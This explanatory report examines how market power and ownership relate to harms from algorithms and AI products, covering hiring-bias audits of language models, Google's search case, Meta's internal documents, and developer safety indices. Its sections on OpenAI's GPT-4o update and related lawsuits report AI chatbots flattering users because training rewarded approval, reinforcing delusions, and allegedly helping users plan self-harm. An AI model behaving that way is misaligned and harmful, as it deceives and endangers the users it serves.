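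The bank in this example has market power only over borrowers who do not compare lenders. If everyone did, it would quote them all 6.25 percent and the gap would disappear. The gap would also disappear if there were no other lender, because the bank would then quote everyone 6.5 percent. This kind of bias therefore depends on the bank having more market power over some borrowers than others. A real monopolist might still charge different prices if one group were willing to pay more than another.

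Bartlett and colleagues also compared traditional lenders with FinTech lenders, which take applications online and rely heavily on algorithms. If loan officers' prejudice caused the whole gap, the gap should be smaller where borrowers don't meet a loan officer. An earlier version of the paper reported that FinTech lenders discriminated about 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders, and people still quote that figure. In the published version, the gaps for GSE loans were similar at the two kinds of lender. For FHA loans, FinTech lenders had smaller gaps among mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015 and among refinancing loans issued in 2018 and 2019. Lenders that use algorithms may remove the bias that comes from loan officers' discretion and still charge more to borrowers who are unlikely to switch lenders.

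The main objection is that the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called "discount points", to get a lower rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone either 6.5 percent with no fee or 6.25 percent for $3,000. A borrower with little cash takes the first offer and a richer one takes the second. Comparing only their interest rates would show a gap, even though the lender treated them alike. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* calls this the "menu problem" and warns that it makes some methods of detecting discrimination unreliable.

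*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) used data on interest rates, discount points and fees. It also found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in discount points offset them. Minority and white borrowers faced the same choices and tended to choose differently, perhaps because they had different amounts of cash available. Total fees did not differ by race. The data covered FHA loans, so the finding is a weaker objection to the results for GSE loans, but it still leaves the size of any discrimination by lenders in doubt. The shopping explanation is plausible and shows how an algorithm could produce such a gap in rates, but the gap does not prove that an algorithm caused it.

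Bartlett and colleagues studied the whole US mortgage market, which has many lenders. Unlike in the face-analysis audits, no single company had to answer for the results, so there is no seller's response to assess.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to do what the hiring software in the first example did. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with a method that economists have long used on human employers. In the original experiments, researchers sent employers invented applications that differed only in the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that applications with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, Kline, Rose and Walters found a callback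 gap of 1.6 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a telephone interview. The gap is the percentage of white-named candidates who get a "yes" minus the percentage of Black-named candidates who do. Only pairs that receive different answers affect it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so its gap was

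(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percent,

or 2.12 percentage points. This was larger than the gap among human employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. The results for five of the models show how much has changed since then:

| Model | Advantage for white names over Black names | Advantage for men over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 2.12 points | 1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | −1.04 | −2.12 |
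| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | −0.14 (no clear gap) | 0.11 (no clear gap) |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later clearly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, and seven of those also passed a stricter test that corrects for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small version of Meta's Llama. Ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women. The largest gap in either direction was 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation.

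On this evidence, the gap first reversed and then, in OpenAI's models, almost disappeared. However, that trend starts from a single model, and other researchers have found less uniform results. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men but gave Black men lower scores than comparable white men. The direction of the racial gap therefore seems to depend on the models and the task.

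A small average gap can also hide much arbitrary treatment. The Llama model that favoured Black names by 3 points gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total, although only their names differed. Most of those differences cancelled out in the average. A model that answered "yes" to every candidate would have no gap, but it would be useless for hiring.

Gao and colleagues tested the models directly, using a short instruction of their own and turning off reasoning in models that offered it. A company that sells hiring software may add other instructions, more information about candidates and its own checks, any of which could increase or reduce the bias. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about products such as Workday's screening software, which nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use and which is now the subject of a class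 action.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed the gap during the later stages of training, when they adjust how a model responds to people. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not examine that training. The pattern appears in models from eight competing American and Chinese developers, so it is hard to attribute to any one company's ethics or market position. Developers probably gain little direct profit from it, because few employers would notice a difference of two interviews in every hundred. Concern about bad publicity and discrimination law is a more likely motive. If developers did overcorrect, they either did not measure the result in hiring or did not consider a small gap in the other direction worth fixing.

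### How sellers responded, and what their motives were

If sellers care mainly about profit, they should correct a bias quickly when the fix is cheap or improves the product, and resist correcting it when the bias earns them money. The entries in the middle column are inferences from how each business works.

| Bias | Probable effect on the seller's profit | What the seller did |
|---|---|---|
| Health scores that understate Black patients' needs | Little or none, because buyers did not notice | Confirmed the fault and worked with the researchers on a new target |
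| Face analysis that fails on darker-skinned women | Negative, because buyers pay for accuracy | The three named companies released better versions within seven months |
| Skewed audiences for job and housing advertisements | Positive, because the skew brings more clicks | Disputed the evidence, and changed the system after a government settlement |
| Higher mortgage rates for minority borrowers | Positive, if lenders charge more to people who do not shop around | No individual lender had to respond |
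| Hiring decisions that depend on a candidate's name | Little or none | Newer models have reversed or nearly closed the gap |

The responses fit that prediction, but there are too few of them to establish it. Facebook, unlike the others, was also facing a federal lawsuit at the time, which gave it reason to deny a fault whether or not the fault was profitable. The health-software maker could cooperate more easily because the researchers had not named it and were working for free. Auditors also tend to pick products they already suspect of having a problem, so their results cannot show how common bias is among commercial systems.

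An audit also cannot establish motive. The test with transparent pictures showed that Facebook's software skewed audiences, but not whether anyone at the company had foreseen this. The health audit came closest, because the maker readily confirmed the fault using its own data and so probably had not been hiding it.

Most audits also lack the comparison needed to test the claims about monopoly and ownership. Raji and Buolamwini compared five companies and Gao and colleagues compared eight, but nearly all of these were ordinary commercial firms with rivals. Nobody ran the same test on a monopolist's product and a competitive one. Nonprofit hospitals and government agencies also developed health software that predicted cost, which suggests that they could have made the same mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure the bias in those systems, so some of these developers may have noticed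 the problem and corrected for it.

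## What company records and lawsuits show about known harms

Unlike outside audits, internal documents sometimes show what managers knew, what alternatives they had and why they chose as they did. The sources of these documents deserve different degrees of trust. A judge or jury decides after hearing the company's answer, while a journalist working from leaked papers sees only what the source passed on. The claims in a legal complaint are allegations, even when it quotes the company's own emails. A company's account of its own mistakes is most believable when it makes the company look bad.

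### Google's study of worse search results

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text advertisements shown alongside the results. Google handled about 89 percent of American searches in 2020, and about 95 percent of those on mobile devices. In 2021 it paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion to make it the default search engine on their products. About half of all American searches went through those defaults.

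Mehta cited Google's own research as evidence of its market power. In 2020 Google studied how lower-quality search results would affect its income, and found that it could make the results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Mehta treated this as equivalent to the power to raise prices, reasoning that only a monopolist can change its product without worrying that users will leave.

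This court finding is unusually direct evidence on monopoly and quality, because few companies measure how much worse they could make a product before losing money. It also fits Amir and colleagues' finding that a monopolist with a fixed price supplies too little quality. That result is relevant here because search is free and Google already has most of the searches that better results might attract.

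However, the study measured what Google could do, and Mehta did not find that the company had actually made its search results worse. He credited it with consistent innovation and the best search engine in the industry. Google may have feared future rivals, or expected poor results to drive users away over a longer period than the study covered. The finding shows that a monopolist can escape the usual commercial penalty for poor quality, but not that it will lower quality as a result.

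Google did lower quality for its advertisers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a short set of slides, quotes Mehta's findings that Google charged more for text advertisements than a competitive market would allow and made the product worse. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their advertisements and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an advertisement for searches similar to the words the advertiser chose. A florist that bids on "wedding flowers" might therefore pay for clicks from people looking for wedding venues.

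None of this concerned safeguards. If users put up with worse search results, they would probably also put up with weaker protection against scams or falsehoods in them, but that is an inference from the ruling.

In his September 2025 remedy ruling, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and its Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some search data with rivals. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for default placement, partly because AI chatbots had begun to threaten Google's position in a way no ordinary search engine had for decades.

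Both sides appealed, and the Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. State governments want a ban on the payments. Without a ban, they say, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Google's argument is about whether it competed lawfully, so the evidence from the 2020 study may still hold even if Google wins.

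### Meta's research on its own users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and US authorities. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) described some of them in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls*. According to a 2020 slide, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

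Meta replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. Its researchers had asked teenagers about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. On all but body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Some findings came from only 40 teenagers. Meta and the newspaper were both relying on teenagers' own views of what caused their feelings. The slides are therefore good evidence that Meta had received a warning, but much weaker evidence that Instagram caused the harm.

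The documents also show that Instagram tried hiding the number of "likes" on posts because teenagers had told researchers that the numbers on their own posts made them anxious. A slide presented to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reported no change in overall well-being. Instagram later let users choose to hide the numbers.

Documents about Facebook's news feed show a clearer choice between safety and engagement. In 2018 the company changed its ranking software to favour posts likely to attract comments and shares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Its data scientists later warned that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff proposed removing the boost the software gave to posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare.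 Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. But according to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

This resembles the choice in the hiring example, since the company knew of a harm, had tried a remedy and limited its use to protect engagement. However, the evidence is a journalists' account of one memo, which Zuckerberg did not write. A Facebook executive told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system, and that the company had a team working to stop them.

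### Scam advertisements and chatbot rules

The most detailed financial evidence comes from *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025), Horwitz's Reuters report on another set of internal documents. In late 2024, Meta estimated that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster. The company banned advertisers only when the software was at least 95 percent certain, and charged higher prices to those it suspected but did not ban. If the software gave each of 1,000 advertisers a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, although about 900 would be fraudsters. Banning them all would also remove about 100 honest businesses, so Meta needed some threshold. But Meta loses revenue when it bans a fraudster, while its users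 bear most of the losses when it does not, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high.

In one document, Meta compared the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the greatest legal risk with the fines it expected, which were up to $1 billion. According to another, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue. Meta also planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 5.8 percent in 2027. A company that completely ignored harm to outsiders would make such a plan only if it expected regulators to intervene.

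Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a better one. He said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a fixed limit. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

Horwitz had earlier obtained Meta's rules for its AI chatbots, which he described in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). The document ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and, on request, to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

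Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and Stone said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with company policy. People wrote and approved these rules, so they were not an unforeseen effect of training. The rules brought Meta no obvious revenue, although a chatbot that refuses less may keep people talking longer.

Rivalry may have played a part. Horwitz reported in *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2025) that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen restrictions on Meta's chatbots, saying he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. The account came from unnamed employees, and Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

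### Meta's trials in 2026

Several of the accusations against Meta reached court in 2026. TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) traces the largest case to 2023, when 29 states alleged that Meta had designed endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations to keep children on its apps for as long as possible. Meta called the states' claims unsubstantiated and pointed to its protections for young users.

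| 2026 | Kind of decision | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Jury verdict, New Mexico | $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook | Decided |
| August | Judge's ruling, New Mexico | $567 million for contributing to a youth mental health crisis | Meta said it would appeal |
| August | Settlement with nearly every state | Up to $18 billion over ten years, and new limits for users under 18 | No admission of wrongdoing |
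| September and October | Jury verdict and judge's penalty, New Mexico | $25 billion for deceiving people about privacy and content moderation | Meta planned to appeal |

The first two decisions bear most directly on known harm. In March, the jury found that Meta had exposed young users to the "twin dangers of sexual exploitation and mental health harm", according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

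The settlement ended the states' trial after about a week, so the court never decided what Meta had known. The day before the deal, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in court that he had hidden safety information from the public. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and can choose a feed that is not personalised. Meta must also stop showing them how many likes a post has, although its own test found no improvement in well-being from hiding likes.

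If Meta pays the full $18 billion, the cost will be $1.8 billion a year, or about 1 percent of its 2024 revenue. (Sorace (2026), in *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children*, puts the total at up to $17.1 billion.)

The $25 billion penalty concerns an older scandal, in which a personality quiz on Facebook harvested data from about 87 million profiles. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained the data and used it to target advertisements in the 2016 election. The jury agreed with New Mexico that Facebook's statements had deceived the state's whole population, including people who had never used Facebook. It found 2.1 million violations on each of several counts and more than 43 million in total, which makes the penalty about $580 per violation.

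Lawyers for New Mexico had asked for up to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. Meta's shares were trading 2 percent higher after the $25 billion penalty was announced, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Investors may have expected the penalty to shrink. Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion, saying the state had not proved that anyone heard the statements at issue or suffered because of them. Legal experts think Meta has a strong case for a reduction, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

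Even a much smaller award would exceed the $1 billion in fines that Meta's staff had expected over scam advertisements. A company that weighs penalties against revenue may therefore cut its safeguards more than is profitable, because it has underestimated how much a court will make it pay.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

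The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

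A simplified formula shows how this can change a model's behaviour. Let P be an answer's score on the older signals, U the users' approval and w the weight on approval, so that the total reward is

R = (1 − w)P + wU.

OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each training signal, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone describes a foolish plan to leave their job. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns a higher total if approval gets less than a third of the weight. Above a third, training teaches the model to flatter. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

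OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy in the new version of GPT-4o before launching it. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the tests required before a launch measured either problem. The standard tests of the model's behaviour gave good results, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the fault.

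OpenAI launched the new version despite the experts' unease because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over faults in behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

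OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it is an admission against the company's own interest. It describes a firm that did not foresee the specific harm, so it is weaker evidence for the profit claim than Meta's memo about reshared posts. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update also counts in its favour. But the company could have delayed the update for a few days with little loss, and it treated users' approval as a reason to overrule its experts. Approval is a proxy for helpfulness that also predicts whether people will come back. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that trial users of the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

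Many customers wanted a warmer model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so much that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing interrupted the conversations. They point out that ChatGPT could already refuse requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before Google's Gemini.

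OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. No court has decided which account is right. A flag from automated software also does not mean that an employee knew of the problem. However, on the day the parents sued, OpenAI itself acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

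Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and breakdowns. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, says three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many people already in crisis use it. But OpenAI has known the approximate scale of the problem since at least October 2025, and it disclosed the figure voluntarily. The company said its newest model gave the desired response in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

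By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits and one each from Florida and British Columbia, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October eight more states sued under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

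The states allege a fault much like the one OpenAI admitted in 2025, but they also allege that the agreeableness was deliberate. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

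OpenAI replies that it offers parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version for teenagers with stricter limits, and that many competitors lack such protections. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company adds that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes. These averages are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT is bad for teenagers in general, but they do little to rebut suits about a small minority, who may talk to it for hours.

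### Character.AI

Character.AI, one of the apps whose farewells De Freitas and colleagues tested, lets users talk to invented characters. One of its founders, Noam Shazeer, had left Google after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He later said there was "too much brand risk" for large companies to launch anything fun. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, which gave it the technology and staff without the risk of launching the product itself.

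In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleges that he became dependent on a chatbot character that had sexual conversations with him and failed to get him help when he talked about killing himself. Character.AI announced new protections on the day she sued and later built a separate model for teenagers. Google said it had played no part in designing or running the service. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, which means only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

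More families sued Character.AI, and regulators questioned the company. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than anything OpenAI or Meta had then done. The change may also have cost less, because the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. Given the lawsuits and regulators' questions, it is hard to tell how much of the decision was voluntary.

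In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. That month Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that it had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October. Anyone with an unsettled claim now has to compete with its other creditors, so the company may be unable to pay what a court awards.

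### Do the companies with the most market power look worst?

The companies with the fewest rivals do not clearly have the worst records, as they should if monopoly made developers careless. Google has the strongest claim to be a monopolist, and its search case showed that it could neglect quality and that it had made its product worse for advertisers. Meta is enormous, but in November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that it held a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. The eight states allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Character.AI had a small share of that crowded market, but the accusations against it were at least as serious as those against OpenAI.

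Competition appears in the records as a reason for haste more often than security from competition does. Zuckerberg reportedly cited his losses to Snapchat and TikTok, and the Raine family alleges that OpenAI was racing against Gemini. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive warned staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and announced a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. Shazeer's remark suggests that Google held back a chatbot to protect its valuable name, much as Shleifer expected Nike to protect its own.

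Evidence from four companies cannot settle the question. The companies sell different products, and there is no common scale for comparing the harm of a misleading advertisement with that of a death. A company can also be a monopolist in one market and a challenger in another, as Google was when it released Gemini. Managers at a monopoly have little reason to write that they feel safe from competitors, so the absence of such memos is weak evidence that market power did not contribute to the harms.

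### Why these records are not typical

Internal documents become public when someone sues the company or leaks them. These documents can prove that companies sometimes sell products they know to be harmful, but not how often, because a company that finds a fault, fixes it and launches late usually leaves no public record. Suppose 100 companies each discover a serious fault, 80 fix it, 20 launch anyway, and lawsuits expose five of the 20. The public sees only those five cases. It would also see five if only ten companies had fixed the fault and lawsuits had exposed five of the other 90.

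Large companies are also easier to expose. They employ more people who might leak documents, and they can pay larger damages, which makes them more attractive to sue. Meta's documents are so revealing partly because the company hired researchers to study harm and let them record their findings. Seeing those findings exposed gives other companies a reason not to study harm. In 2025 current and former Meta employees alleged that its lawyers had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies in that division since 2022, including some on young people's safety.

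Google was more careful about what its staff wrote. Judge Mehta noted that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence, and that for years it had deleted their internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. He declined to punish Google for this because the missing messages would not have changed his decision on liability. The 2020 quality study survived, but Google may have had other studies like it that were lost.

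## Comparing AI developers with different owners

Researchers who compile indices ask the same questions about all the leading developers, including those that have not faced lawsuits or leaks. Two such indices include developers controlled by a nonprofit, a hedge fund or founders, so the scores provide a rough test of whether ownership structure is related to conduct.

### Grades for nine developers

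The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (published plans for handling dangerous models), existential safety (preparation for systems that people might lose control of), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

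| Developer | Who owns and controls it | Corporate form | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and staff own it; a trust with no financial stake chooses a growing share of the directors | Public benefit corporation | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and staff own most of it; a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it | Public benefit corporation | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose two founders hold about half the votes | Part of a listed company | 2.01 | C |
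| Meta | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Listed company | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Founders, investors and public shareholders in Hong Kong | Listed company | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group, a Chinese technology company | Part of a listed company | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | For-profit company | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | For-profit company | 0.47 | F |
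| Mistral | Founders and private investors in France and abroad | For-profit company | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the only public benefit corporations among the nine companies, took the top two places. If corporate form were unrelated to the scores, the chance of that would be 1 in 36. But other features fit the ranking about as well. For example, the top four companies are all American and have enormous resources. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and the founders of both companies worried about dangerous AI from the beginning. That concern could have led to both the unusual structures and the better grades, even if the structures had no effect.

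Google and Meta have very similar ownership. Both are listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising, and their founders hold shares with extra votes. Yet Google DeepMind scored 0.69 more than Meta and only 0.27 less than OpenAI, which is under nonprofit control. The differences between Google and Meta therefore matter more to these grades than those between Google and OpenAI.

The ranking is also slightly circular because one of the four governance indicators is a company's legal structure, so Anthropic and OpenAI could gain marks simply for being public benefit corporations. If the whole governance domain is left out and the other letter grades are converted to numbers, the top four stay in the same order, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks by about a quarter.

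Changes over time are also hard to link to ownership. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, xAI scored 1.17 and ranked fourth. By the following summer it had a new owner and its score had fallen by 0.52. But over the same months DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 with no change of owner, and Meta's rose by 0.22 with no change of controlling shareholder. Small changes in score may also mean nothing, because the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer.

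### What the grades measure

Much of the evidence behind the grades is what companies say about themselves. The institute cannot check most of it and has to assume that official reports are true. Companies that disclose little lose marks even if they do more in private. The four companies that did not answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are among the five lowest scorers.

The institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report concerns anonymously. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, so on this measure a company's legal form made almost no difference. The reviewers also found that the way OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated people who spoke up did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

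The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organisation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. One of the seven reviewers leads a youth advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court. Someone who cared most about bias in hiring software would have chosen other indicators and might have ranked the companies differently, though none of this makes the grades wrong.

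No developer scored above a C+. These grades are consistent with all of them underinvesting in safeguards, but they don't prove it, because the reviewers used their own standards of good practice and did not compare the costs of better safeguards with the benefits.

### Companies that sell to businesses disclose more

A second index measures only how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its training data sources, publishes the results of risk tests before a launch or reports how often it enforces its rules for users. Outsiders need disclosure to judge whether other safeguards work, but disclosure alone does not prevent harm.

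IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three years. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, but much of that fall could come from changes in method. More than half of the indicators were new, others had become stricter, and the set of companies was different. A fairer comparison uses only the nine companies scored in both years, and seven of those scored lower the second time. Some had become more secretive. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but declined to in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and its score dropped from 60 to 31. Meta, which Zuckerberg controlled throughout, went from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions.

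Wan and colleagues also sorted companies by whether they sold to consumers, businesses or both. They counted a company as selling to consumers if it offered a mobile app, and to businesses if it let other developers build on its model.

| Main customers | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM (95), Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), Amazon (39) | 68 |
| Both | Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), xAI (14), Alibaba and DeepSeek | about 30 |
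| Consumers | Meta (31), Midjourney (14) | about 22 |

A business that builds on an AI model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests before buying. IBM advertises its models on these points. Most consumers could do little with such information. This pattern fits Tsoy's model, in which a provider gains from safety when its business customers would otherwise pay for accidents.

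Seven of the companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average, partly because they used the reports to release new information. All four business-focused companies wrote their own. But the other three that did so, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36 against the business group's 68, so the difference in reporting cannot explain all of the business group's lead.

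The gap does depend on three companies: IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon scored about the same as Google, which sells to everyone. The three may also have had less to lose by being open. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, which is small compared with the cost of frontier models, and rivals would learn little from how IBM spent it. Google refused to say how much computing it had used because the figure could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic, despite its public benefit status, gave similar reasons for withholding information on 27 indicators, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property.

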